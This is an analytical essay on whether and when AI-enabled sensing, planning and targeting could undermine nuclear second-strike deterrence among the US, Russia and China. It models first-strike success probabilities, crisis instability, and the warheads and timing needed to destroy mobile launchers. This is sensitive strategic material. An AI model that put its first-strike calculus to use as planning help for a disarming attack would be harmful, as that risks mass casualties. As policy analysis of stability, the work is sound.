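# Capability thresholds at which AI would flip deterrence between peer states

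## Nuclear deterrence between peers and what would count as flipping it

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading a rival from an act, above all a nuclear attack, by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. If two countries both have nuclear weapons and one attacks, the other retaliates with whatever weapons it has left. A government that foresees this has a strong reason not to attack. When each side can retaliate this way, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, dates its restraining effect on great-power conflict to the late 1950s.

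Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that would still work after an attack. A few dozen missiles that nobody can find would deter better than a thousand parked in one field, where a few warheads could destroy them all. The ability to retaliate devastatingly after absorbing a nuclear attack is called a second-strike capability. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who worked on technology competition with China, called it the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence in an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. As long as two rivals both have it, a first strike by either would be suicidal. Such rivals are peers, even when their arsenals differ greatly in size. The main peers today are the United States, Russia and China.

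Retaliation deters by punishment, because even a successful attack would bring the attacker too much harm to be worthwhile. A state can also deter by denial, which means convincing a rival that an attack would fail. Missile defences deter this way, but they also protect a country from retaliation for an attack of its own, so a rival may see them as preparation for a first strike. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that Russia's leaders have long held that US missile defences endanger the credibility of Russian retaliation.

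A counterforce strike targets the opponent's nuclear forces, not its cities. The most ambitious kind is a disarming strike, which leaves the victim unable to inflict unacceptable damage in return. An attacker may instead settle for damage limitation, which reduces retaliation without preventing it. The difference matters for AI because better sensors could help greatly with damage limitation even if a disarming strike stayed out of reach. For example, an attacker that destroys 80% of a 500-warhead force greatly limits the damage but still faces retaliation with the remaining 100 warheads.

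### How the three countries protect their forces

A silo is a hardened underground tube that protects a missile with concrete, but the rival already knows where it is. A mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries a nuclear missile, survives by moving and hiding. Russia and China both use them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that the United States does not, because nobody thought the public would accept nuclear missiles on the roads. Ballistic missile submarines survive by staying undetected, often for months at a time. Bombers on the ground are easy targets and survive an attack only if they take off before the warheads land.

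*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates all three arsenals as of January 2026. The table below uses its figures, except that the split of Russia's land-based missiles between silos and vehicles comes from Kristensen and colleagues.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles in silos | 400 | 126 | 343 launchers, many empty |
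| Intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers | 0 | 198 | 132 |
| Ballistic missile submarines (missiles they can carry) | 14 (280) | 13 (208) | 6 (72) |
| Bombers with a nuclear role | 65 | 60 | 20 |
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads deployed with forces | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |

The Chinese column is the least certain. The US Department of Defense assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, so many of the silos are probably empty. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, uses the Pentagon's numbers to count 400 Chinese intercontinental missiles, or 550 if China filled every launcher. Empty silos still have some deterrent value, because an attacker that cannot tell which ones hold missiles has to aim at all of them. China also has about 300 launchers for shorter-range DF-26 missiles, and Kristensen and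 Korda assign a third of them to nuclear missions.

The three countries would lose their ability to retaliate in different ways. The United States keeps about 970 of its 1,770 deployed warheads on submarines, so a method of finding submarines would hurt it more than any method of finding vehicles. At any time, two of its fourteen submarines are probably in long-term maintenance without missiles, and one or two others may also be out of action. Russia spreads its deployed warheads more evenly between land and sea. China stores nearly all of its warheads separately from the missiles that would carry them. A surprise attack on China in peacetime would therefore face a small ready force and storage sites, whereas an attack late in a crisis would face loaded launchers that had already left their bases. An estimate of how good AI must be to disarm China means little unless it specifies which of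 these situations it applies to.

A state can also protect its silo-based missiles by launching on warning, which means firing them in retaliation when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Knowing exactly where a silo is doesn't help an attacker if the missile has already left, but under this policy a false alarm can start a war. Most land-based missiles take a little under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. According to the Pentagon assessments that Kristensen and Korda cite, China's satellites can detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. That leaves some 25 minutes to check the warning, decide and fire, and less if the missile comes from a nearby submarine.

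### Stability in a crisis and in peacetime

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even if war looks likely, because both can retaliate whatever happens. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, treats it as the core of strategic stability: two sides that both want to avoid war feel no pressure to attack pre-emptively, and any war that breaks out is one that somebody chose.

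Arms-race stability concerns the years between crises, and holds when neither side has much reason to enlarge or change its forces in response to the other's. Lewis describes how it is now failing. China's build-up has no clear endpoint, so it pushes the United States first to put more warheads on its existing missiles and later to build more missiles, which in turn pushes Russia. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, but it expired in February 2026. Russia has said it will keep to the limits as long as the United States does.

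Crisis stability can survive an arms race. If two countries each build more hidden submarines, neither gets closer to a successful first strike.

### Where the phrase comes from

The idea of a threshold that "flips" deterrence comes from *AI and International Security*, a paper OpenAI published in February 2026 (Pruet, Makanju, Reiber and Achiam, 2026). The paper lists the features of AI most likely to affect relations between states, starting with "capability thresholds that flip deterrence dynamics", a phrase it does not define. The list also includes the resources a country needs to keep up and the speed at which an advantage spreads to others.

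The paper bases its list on existing literature and interviews with senior figures in national security, along with some experts on AI and economics. The acknowledgements name 18 people, including leaders of the Los Alamos and Sandia nuclear weapons laboratories, a former US national security adviser, a former secretary of the Navy, the head of the research organisation RAND and OpenAI's own chief economist. The paper reports these conversations through quotations and general impressions, without tallying who held which view. Such interviews are a good way to learn what worries experienced officials, but they cannot show where a threshold lies.

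Pruet and colleagues see three pathways by which AI could change relations between states, and for each they pick out one question that AI developers could help to answer:

- The ability to project force, and with it deterrence. Will AI greatly speed up the science behind weapons and defences?
- The resources that national power depends on. Does an advantage in computing turn into an advantage in power?
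- The ability to understand what rivals are doing. Will AI shorten the time for which a state can keep a secret?

They cover general-purpose AI that plans, reasons and coordinates. They exclude narrower systems for image recognition and the last stages of targeting, although hunting mobile launchers would depend heavily on those systems.

The paper avoids predicting dates or end-states. It argues that reasonable experts disagree even about whether AI will let small groups undermine states or upset the basic incentives for pre-emption, while nobody seriously debates this about lasers or hypersonic missiles, whose futures are also uncertain. It calls the range of uncertainty about AI "so large as to be unhelpful", and none of the interviewees expressed confidence in predicting the outcome. The paper suggests some measures of national computing capacity that governments could track, but gives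 no figure for how capable an AI system must be before deterrence changes.

From here on, a capability threshold means a level of performance, relative to the opponent's defences, at which the incentives that sustain deterrence reverse. An AI benchmark score alone cannot be such a threshold, because the threshold depends on what a military can do with the system against an opponent that is trying to counter it. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI's military consequences depend more on organisations than on the capabilities of any single model, and several people OpenAI interviewed also considered adoption the decisive factor.

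### Three meanings of "flip"

In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", in a declaration that Lewis quotes. The claim that a nuclear war cannot be won is factual, and it stays true only while each country can retaliate. Deterrence involves at least three conditions that can fail separately, so a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI is too simple when it offers two possibilities: either advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact and the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, or AI challenges deterrence and everyone is in danger.

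One side may become able to disarm the other. If the United States could track every Chinese submarine and mobile launcher while its own submarines stayed as well hidden as before, it could strike first and escape serious retaliation. A Chinese first strike would still bring a devastating reply. China might be tempted to fire its missiles before losing them, but firing would not save it. If the United States kept its new ability secret, it would gain no bargaining power, because China would go on acting as though its deterrent worked.

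Both sides may gain by striking first even though neither can disarm the other. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, with ten warheads on every missile, and two warheads aimed at a silo destroy it nine times out of ten. A first strike uses 200 warheads, or 20 missiles, and leaves the victim with about 10 missiles carrying 100 warheads, which is enough to ruin any country. But if either government expects war anyway, it will face those 100 warheads if it strikes first and up to 800 if it waits.

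With one warhead per missile and the same accuracy, the incentive disappears. The attacker would need 200 missiles to aim two at each silo, and it has 100. Firing one at each silo would use its entire force and leave the victim with about 32 missiles, if each shot succeeds or fails independently. So the danger depends on how the two forces are built as well as on their accuracy. AI could also create pressure to strike first. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a crisis in which linked sensors threaten submarines and mobile launchers, and nuclear powers feel they must strike before a rival uses the tracking against them.

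The third possibility is coercion without any fighting. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that between nuclear powers the "balance of nerves" matters more than the balance of power. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and US conventional forces are far stronger, yet Washington faces firm limits on what it can make Moscow do, because Moscow can always threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war over matters it cares about enough. Deterrence would flip if such threats stopped working, which could happen without any real change in the military balance. A government that wrongly believed a rival's AI had found its submarines might give way in a territorial dispute, even though the submarines were all still hidden and neither side had anything to gain by attacking.

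Each of these changes therefore has its own threshold. Coercion depends heavily on what leaders believe. Pressure to strike first depends on how much each side would gain by going first. Disarming a peer depends on how little of its nuclear force survives, so it requires a very high success rate.

### Three routes to undermining a second strike

Winter-Levy and Lalwani described to 80,000 Hours three ways in which a state could take away a rival's second-strike capability. It could locate and destroy all of the rival's weapons before they launch, including those on submarines and mobile launchers. It could disable the networks that carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces, so that surviving weapons are not launched. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop the missiles the rival launches. They treat it as a separate question whether achieving any of these would bring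 political dominance.

An attacker can combine the routes, and their effects multiply. If a first strike destroys 90% of a force of 400 warheads, 40 remain. If broken communications keep half of those from launching, 20 are launched, and if defences stop half of those, 10 arrive. This helps to explain why imperfect missile defences worry Russia and China. Lalwani thinks US defences would probably work against a lone missile but that their hit rate would fall dramatically against a barrage, and a first strike would make the barrage smaller. This calculation is too favourable to the attacker, because it assumes that each stage works independently of the others. An assault on command networks could trigger the launch it was meant to prevent if the victim notices it too early.

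Better planning and faster research mostly affect deterrence through these same routes. A planning system might coordinate simultaneous attacks on hundreds of targets, and a research system might design a sensor that finds submarines or an interceptor cheap enough to build in thousands. But better planning and research might also help a state get its way without threatening any of its rival's warheads. A state that could plan further ahead than its rival in a conventional war or a negotiation might draw it into what Pruet and colleagues call traps.

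## How good a first strike must be before deterrence fails

To disarm a peer completely, an attacker has to destroy all of its many weapons. If the peer has N weapons and the attacker has a chance p of destroying each one, the chance that none survives is p to the power N, assuming the attempts are independent. The table below shows this chance for 100 weapons.

| Chance of destroying each weapon (p) | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
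|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

An attacker that destroys nine weapons out of ten on average has only about one chance in 38,000 of destroying all 100.

Smooth progress in p produces a sudden rise in the last column. Suppose better sensors halve the attacker's failure rate every year, starting from 10%. The chance of complete success is still only 0.6% after one year and 8% after two, but it then climbs to 28%, 53% and 73% over the next three. It climbs so quickly because the average number of survivors falls from well above one to below one, and the chance of complete success depends almost entirely on that average.

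Larger forces are harder to eliminate. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher would have a 27% chance of destroying all 132 of China's intercontinental mobile launchers and a 14% chance of destroying all 198 of Russia's. It would still have to deal with the silos, submarines and bombers.

To destroy a weapon, the attacker must find it, hit it and have its own warhead work. *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan 1997), a Los Alamos technical note, puts the chance that one warhead destroys a missile at probably 0.6 to 0.8. Six independent shots at 0.8 would destroy the target more than 99.99% of the time. But if the attacker knows where a launcher is only 99% of the time, its chance of destroying the launcher with aimed shots cannot exceed 0.99, however many it fires. AI could therefore matter most in finding the weapons.

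In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) used a simple model of a nuclear exchange to argue that the United States could conceivably disarm both Russia and China. Even if such a model is right about the weapons, a government would still have to decide whether any political dispute is worth the remaining risk.

### The break-even success probability

Let V be what the attacker gains from a fully successful strike, and D what it loses if the strike fails and the rival retaliates. If the strike succeeds with probability π, its average value is πV − (1 − π)D. Suppose for now that waiting is safe and has a value of zero. Attacking and waiting are then equally good when

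π = D/(V + D).

A first strike breaks even when its probability of success is D/(V + D), where V is the value of victory and D is the damage from retaliation. If D is 100 times V, the break-even probability is 100/101, or about 0.99. To reach that against 100 weapons, the attacker would need about a 0.9999 probability of destroying each one. The failure rate it can accept for each weapon is roughly V/(N × D), where N is the number of weapons, so a defender that doubles its number of hidden weapons halves that rate.

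Tan (2026) applies a version of this condition to a nuclear standoff in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper mainly about the race to develop AI. Tan solves for the prize instead of the probability and adds a fixed cost of attacking, I, so the prize must be worth at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π. When I is zero, this is the same equation rearranged, and a strike with a 90% chance of success makes sense only if victory is worth at least a ninth of the loss from retaliation. The required prize grows with D, as in ordinary deterrence.

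Tan's version also assumes that a state that waits will survive, which is reasonable in calm times but not in a severe crisis. Glenn Kent, a US Air Force general who later worked as an analyst at RAND, criticised this assumption in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008). He thought leaders in a crisis would compare striking first with the risk of being struck first, so the expected harm from waiting would be the harm from being struck multiplied by the chance of being struck.

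Let r be that chance, and suppose that being struck costs D, the same as a failed attack. Waiting is now worth −rD, and the break-even falls to

π = (1 − r)D/(V + D).

With r at 0.2 and D still 100 times V, the threshold falls from 0.99 to about 0.79. The technical requirement loosens by much more. Against 100 weapons, the attacker could miss about one target in 430 and still meet the threshold, compared with one in 10,000 before. A 20% fear of attack therefore brings the attacker as close to the threshold as a 23-fold reduction in its miss rate would.

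Fear of being attacked can lead a government to strike first even if it wants nothing from a war. Suppose a leader thinks a completely successful strike would be a disaster, because of the fallout and the millions of deaths, but only a tenth as bad as suffering retaliation. If waiting were safe, the leader would have no reason to attack, however likely the strike was to succeed. If there were a 20% chance that the rival would attack, striking first would become the better choice once its chance of complete success exceeded about 89%.

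In the RAND paper *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) asked how likely a rival's attack would have to be before striking looked better than waiting. He called this probability the "critical risk". In the notation here it is 1 − π(V + D)/D. If a first strike has a 37% chance of success, a government would have to think its rival 63% likely to attack before striking made sense. If the chance of success is 90%, it would have to think an attack only 9% likely.

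Ellsberg applied this to a proposal to put US missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would hardly reduce what the Soviet Union could gain by striking first, because Soviet forces could destroy them without warning. But they would strengthen a US first strike, which would make waiting look worse to Moscow and lower its critical risk. They would also give Moscow more reason to expect a US attack. An AI system that found Russian or Chinese launchers but did nothing to protect US forces would change the incentives in the same way.

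### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

To estimate r, a government has to ask what it would do in its rival's place, and the rival has to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem with a householder who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether such fears could multiply between two rational players who both understand their situation.

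*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) gives a fuller version, in which the simplest model shows no such multiplication. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and if both attack, both get 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by mistake, and both sides know these chances. Both sides still choose peace if both chances are 20%, and both attack if they are 80%. If either side's chance is even slightly above 50%, the other attacks to protect itself, and the first, knowing this, attacks too.

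The break-even formula gives the same all-or-nothing result. Suppose two countries each have an 85% chance of disarming the other, and D is 100 times V. The critical risk for each is then about 14%. If both countries agree that one of them has a 13% chance of attacking by mistake, both wait. If that chance is 15%, the other country has reason to attack deliberately, and the first now faces near-certain war. AI could start this without making either government more aggressive, simply by raising the chance of a successful strike until the critical risk fell below the existing risk of error.

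Schelling also considered how likely an attack is to achieve surprise. If that chance is Q and a successful surprise is worth h, peace is stable when each side's chance of attacking by mistake is below 1 − Qh. With h at 0.5, raising Q from 0.2 to 1 cuts the tolerable risk of a mistaken attack from 90% to 50%. A country can therefore be safer if it is worse at surprise attack, provided its rival can see this. Schelling recommended that a country in this position visibly reduce its own capacity. This would be hard to do with software, because it is harder to verify that a government has not trained a tracking model than to count its launchers.

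Fears do compound in Schelling's analysis once warning systems can make mistakes. A government can set its system to react to weaker evidence, which makes a real attack less likely to surprise it but a false alarm more likely to trigger a launch. When the danger of attack rises, the government is usually better off accepting more false alarms. Its rival sees the greater risk of an accidental launch and makes its own system more sensitive too. Each response is reasonable on its own, but together they make war more likely, and both sides would be better off if they agreed to make their systems less sensitive. Schelling pointed out that such an agreement would be hard to enforce because it concerns how officers will interpret evidence in a future emergency. Countries that launch on warning face this problem most directly.

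### Doubt about the whole method

The p^N calculation assumes that misses are independent. But a convincing decoy, or false data that the rival has planted in the attacker's sensors, could fool the attacker everywhere at once, which is called a common-mode failure. If there is a 5% chance that the whole method does not work, the chance of complete success is 0.95 × p^N, which cannot exceed 95% however high p is.

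When waiting is safe and the break-even is 0.99, a 5% doubt about the method rules out an attack. If r is 0.2, as it might be in a crisis, the break-even falls to 0.79, and an attacker with the same doubt could still reach it by missing no more than about one target in 550. When D is much larger than V, an attack can make sense only if the leader's doubt about the method is no larger than the fear of being attacked, give or take a percentage point. The risk of common-mode failure is therefore a strong deterrent to a calculated attack outside a crisis, but a weak one to a government that fears it is about to be attacked.

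Linked failures can also help the attacker. Suppose two methods each destroy an average of 90 out of 100 weapons. The first tracks each launcher separately and its misses are independent, so its chance of destroying all 100 is almost zero. The second breaks into the network that reports every launcher's position. It exposes all of them 90% of the time and none otherwise, so it has a 90% chance of complete success. Using p to the power N to argue that a disarming strike is practically impossible therefore fails if the attacker has a method of the second kind.

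*One Hundred Nuclear Wars* (Blair, Esin and colleagues, 2011) simulates a nuclear exchange many times with random outcomes to test whether smaller US and Russian forces would still deter each other. The range of results this produces is an improvement on a single average, but the modeller still has to decide which failures happen together.

It is unclear whether AI could ever remove a leader's doubt about a strike that cannot be tested. Nikita Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours whether the president would accept without question that an AI system could locate all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. Part of that claim is testable. Analysts could compare the system's predictions with launchers they have located by other means, and if it got thousands right, they would have good evidence about p in peacetime.

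A government would have little evidence about how well the whole method works. To be 95% confident that a method fails no more than one time in twenty, an engineer would want 59 complete trials without a failure, but a government cannot test a full strike against a rival that is trying to survive it. The rival may also keep some of its decoys, hiding places and wartime procedures in reserve, so even a perfect peacetime record would not show that the method works against them.

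AI could still considerably reduce an attacker's doubt about whether it has located a rival's launchers. It might search for ways the rival could fool the detection system, or combine detection methods that are unlikely to fail together. Two methods that each fail 5% of the time would both fail only 0.25% of the time if their errors were independent. But a decoy that copied a launcher's shape, heat and radio signals could fool both. The best evidence would probably come from inside the rival's command system, though the rival might have planted it.

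AI probably could not remove all doubt that a first strike would disarm the rival. It may not need to, because in a crisis a 5% or 10% chance of failure could be low enough for deterrence to fail. Leaders also act on their own estimate of that chance, which may differ from what the evidence supports. A president who trusted a flawed system too much could decide that a strike was worth the risk without being able to disarm the rival.

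### How many surviving warheads deter

So far, one surviving weapon has counted as failure. If the attacker would accept a few, the requirement drops sharply. For a 99% chance of success against 100 weapons:

| Survivors the attacker would accept | Targets it can afford to miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| One | about 1 in 670 |
| Five | about 1 in 55 |

The last row corresponds to a p of about 0.982, so the dispute over how much retaliation a government would tolerate matters more than most improvements in sensors.

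Strategists disagree about how good a first strike must be. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a 2023 chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an optimistic camp that expects even a vulnerable arsenal to deter strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. On that view, deterrence would fail only if the attacker were near the first row. By contrast, Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent, and that technology is eroding states' ability to hide and protect their weapons. Ellsberg cited an older warning from the strategist Albert Wohlstetter that a badly exposed US force might threaten Russia with less destruction than it had already suffered in its history, and that in abnormal conditions the alternative to war might look very bad.

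The optimists have the better case for ordinary disputes, because it is hard to think of a trade or territorial quarrel for which an American or Chinese leader would knowingly give up even one large city. Wohlstetter's point is stronger when a government believes that a much larger attack is already coming, since being hit by a handful of warheads in retaliation would then be the less terrible outcome.

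Surviving weapons also differ greatly in how much damage they can do. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory. Five surviving submarines would therefore be too many even for an attacker that could tolerate five surviving vehicles.

A defender that needs a fixed number of surviving missiles can also make the attacker's task harder by starting with more. Schelling supposed that 100 surviving missiles are enough to deter and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. Against 200 missiles, the attacker must fire just over 200. Against 400 it needs more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. Each doubling of the defender's force therefore raises the ratio of attacking to defending missiles that the attacker needs. This advantage depends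 on the attacker having to use a missile for each attempt, so a cheap way of disabling many launchers at once would remove it.

### Kent and Thaler's stability index

A failed first strike may still destroy most of the rival's weapons, so it can be less bad than being struck. The earlier break-even formula treated the two as equally bad. If F is the loss from a failed first strike, the break-even probability becomes (F − rD)/(V + F). When F is half of D and D is 100 times V, the break-even is 0.59 at r = 0.2 and zero at r = 0.5. At zero, striking looks as good as waiting even with no chance of disarming the rival, and at any higher r it looks better.

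Kent and his RAND colleague David Thaler built an index in 1989 to measure how much each side would gain by going first. As Kent explains in his memoir, they first estimated the cost of a war to each side as

cost = damage to itself + 0.3 × (1 − damage to the rival),

with damage as a fraction of everything of value, including population, industry and leadership. The second term reflects the assumption that each side also wants to hurt the other but cares less about this than about protecting itself. They then divided each side's cost of striking first by its cost of striking second, and multiplied the two ratios. An index of 1 means that nobody gains by going first. An index near zero means that at least one side could escape almost all the cost by doing so.

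For example, suppose whoever strikes first suffers 40% damage and inflicts 80%. The cost of going first is 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.46, and the cost of going second is 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.98. The ratio of the first cost to the second is 0.47 for each side, and the index is 0.22. Both sides would have a strong reason to go first if they expected war, even though neither can disarm the other and the attacker would still lose 40% of what it values.

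Kent used the index to compare forces and put little weight on its absolute level. He was surprised to find that sending submarines to sea and mobile missiles out of their garrisons during a crisis made the balance more stable, because it left fewer easy targets, although most people regard such alerts as dangerous. He was also surprised that hidden missiles that violated a treaty could be stabilising. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) had already concluded that cutting the number of weapons does little for stability and can reduce it, because the types of weapons and how they are based matter more. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) judged the US–Soviet balance robust but found that nationwide missile defences would generally weaken it.

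Canavan's note used a similar index, the ratio of the two costs for a pair of identical forces. With 1,000 missiles on each side and three warheads per missile, the index was about 1 when each warhead had a 40% chance of destroying its target, about 0.6 at 60%, and about 0.25 when the chance was very high. With one warhead per missile, it stayed near 1. When missiles carry several warheads, AI that improved targeting could therefore increase the pressure to strike first long before it gave either side a good chance of destroying the other's whole arsenal.

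The index depends on several judgements, including the weight of 0.3 and the curve that converts warheads into damage. Kent's team estimated that 2,000 weapons would destroy 80% of what the United States valued but only about 55% of what the Soviet Union did. Canavan acknowledged that analysts could replace the ratio of the costs with the difference between them, or with the cost of striking second alone. He noted that this last measure gives very different results from the others in important cases. The index also leaves out r, so it cannot show when a government would attack. It is most useful for judging whether a new sensor or weapon improves or worsens stability.

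### Whether leaders would calculate this way

Nobody knows the values of V and D, but in a crisis the break-even depends little on their exact ratio, as long as D is much larger. With r at 0.2, raising D from 100 to 1,000 times V moves the break-even only from 0.79 to 0.80. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers it from 0.89 to 0.69. The most important estimate is therefore r, a guess about the rival's intentions that leaders have to make quickly and on poor evidence.

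Ellsberg listed several reasons why a rival might attack even when US estimates showed that it should not. The estimates could be wrong, the situation could change, the rival could act on impulse, or a subordinate could act without authority. Ellsberg recommended a wide margin between the value of waiting and the value of striking, so that ordinary mistakes would not lead to an attack. On this view, AI could weaken deterrence by narrowing that margin, even if the estimates always favored waiting.

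Kent accepted that stress, false information and misread intentions could cause a war, but he left them out of his index because he did not think anyone could quantify them. Davis's 1989 RAND report, *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, put human judgement at the centre and warned that leaders might strike first out of desperation or fatalism. The break-even formula can represent a fatalistic leader, but not how the leader became fatalistic. If a leader is convinced that the rival will attack whatever happens, r is 1 and the break-even success probability is zero.

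## Finding mobile land-based missiles

Silos protect missiles much less than they used to. Lieber and Press estimate in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center brief, that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and would now have about a 90% chance. If an attacker aimed two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and the misses were independent, only about two silos would survive. According to *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken 2020), this is one reason nearly every nuclear power except the United States has come to prefer mobile missiles since the 1990s.

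To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect a vehicle, recognise it as a launcher, track it, decide to attack and get a weapon there before the launcher moves too far. AI could speed up all of these steps except the weapon's flight, which takes longest.

### How quickly the attacker must act

Suppose the attacker knows exactly where a launcher was at some moment, and the launcher can drive at speed v. After a time t it could be anywhere within a circle of radius vt. If one warhead destroys launchers within a distance R, the attacker needs roughly (vt/R)² warheads to cover the circle. A large barrage would need about a fifth more, because the areas the warheads destroy must overlap to leave no gaps. On a single road the launcher can only go forwards or backwards, so the number falls to vt/R.

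At 40 km/h, with R equal to 5 km, one warhead is enough only if the total delay is less than 7.5 minutes.

| Time since last known position | Distance the launcher could have driven | Warheads needed in open country | Warheads needed on one road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 5 km | 1 | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 4 | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 16 | 4 |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 64 | 8 |
| 4 hours | 160 km | 1,024 | 32 |

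Long-range missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024), an assessment of small satellites, hypersonic weapons, machine learning, cyber weapons and quantum sensing. Cruise missiles would take hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China. Even if every earlier step took no time, an attacker using ballistic missiles would need between 7 and 28 warheads per launcher in open country. Fetter and Sankaran themselves expect a barrage to take several warheads, and up to a dozen, for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can use many roads or leave them.

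At 16 warheads per launcher, a barrage would take 3,168 warheads against Russia's 198 mobile intercontinental launchers and 2,112 against China's 132. Either total exceeds the 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed. If every launcher were confined to a single road, the totals would fall to 792 and 528. AI may therefore help the attacker most by predicting where a launcher can go. If a model trained on a brigade's habits could rule out 90% of the circle, the attacker would need about two warheads per launcher instead of 16. The defender could respond by choosing routes at random, although the weight of the vehicles limits which routes they can use.

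The political decision doesn't have to add to the delay, because a president could authorise the attack first and let planners load the latest positions just before launch. But loading them also takes time. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) cites a 1988 analysis for the US Air Force, which found that better procedures could cut the time needed to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. That alone was more than the 7.5 minutes in this example. The Air Force has since upgraded the system twice, and AI could speed up matching hundreds of warheads to changing positions.

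Perfect tracking until the attacker launches would not be enough to destroy mobile launchers, even those that spend most of the day parked. With China's present warning system, crews might receive an order to move about five minutes after the attacker launched. If the attacker's missile took 30 minutes to arrive, they could drive almost 17 km in the remaining time, and the attacker would need 11 warheads for each launcher. Crews with loaded missiles could also fire them. The attacker would have to delay the warning, strike from much closer or steer its weapons after launching them.

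The speed of hypersonic gliders would not help. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a glider covers 6,000 km in about 19 minutes and an ordinary warhead takes 25, but a ballistic missile on a flattened path arrives two to four minutes sooner than the glider. All these times are at least twice the limit.

Steering warheads in flight would help much more. A launcher could move only 1.3 km in the two minutes after its position was last updated. But Fetter and Sankaran note that the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive information after launch, for fear that an enemy could interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Its ballistic missile warheads also cannot manoeuvre once the missile has released them, about ten minutes into the flight. If updates stopped at that point, the launcher would still have 20 minutes of a 30-minute flight in which to move, and destroying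 it would take about seven warheads. Warheads that manoeuvre on re-entering the atmosphere have existed since the 1970s, so the obstacle is weapon design and secure communications. To overcome it, a country would have to build and deploy many new missiles, which a rival would probably notice more easily than a better tracking model.

### What the sensors can see

Optical satellites take detailed pictures but need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have over land about 30% of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked hourly weather records for two US submarine bases and two bomber bases and found that all four were visible at once for only 64 hours in 2021. Planet's 21 SkySat satellites passed over a given target an average of six times a day in 2024, and the company planned to raise this to as many as 30. Six evenly spaced passes leave gaps of four hours, as in the last row of the table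 above. Thirty would leave gaps of 48 minutes, long enough for a launcher to drive 32 km. AI can shorten the time between taking an image and understanding it, but it cannot replace images missed because of darkness, clouds or gaps between passes.

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. They can image the ground or detect moving vehicles by the slight change in frequency of the reflected signal. The second method loses a launcher when it stops, so an attacker needs both. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined a constellation of 21 large radar satellites designed for this task. The constellation would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area 20–40% of the time, with an average wait of seven minutes. On the most optimistic assumptions, it could have observed fairly fast vehicles 40–67%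 of the time, with an average wait of 2.5 to 6.5 minutes. Raising imaging coverage to 75% at the same one-metre resolution would have taken 88 satellites at about $1 billion each.

Satellites have since become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites that weigh 85 kg, cost $5–10 million and can resolve details as small as 25 cm. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could monitor the Earth's surface persistently. But each ICEYE satellite covers only about a hundredth of the area per orbit that one of the 2007 designs would have covered. Matching the coverage of one large satellite would therefore take a hundred small ones, which would cost $0.5–1 billion, about the same as the large satellite or perhaps half as much. Small satellites are much better value for an attacker that already knows which few areas to watch, because a hundred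 of them pass over a given area far more often than one large satellite does.

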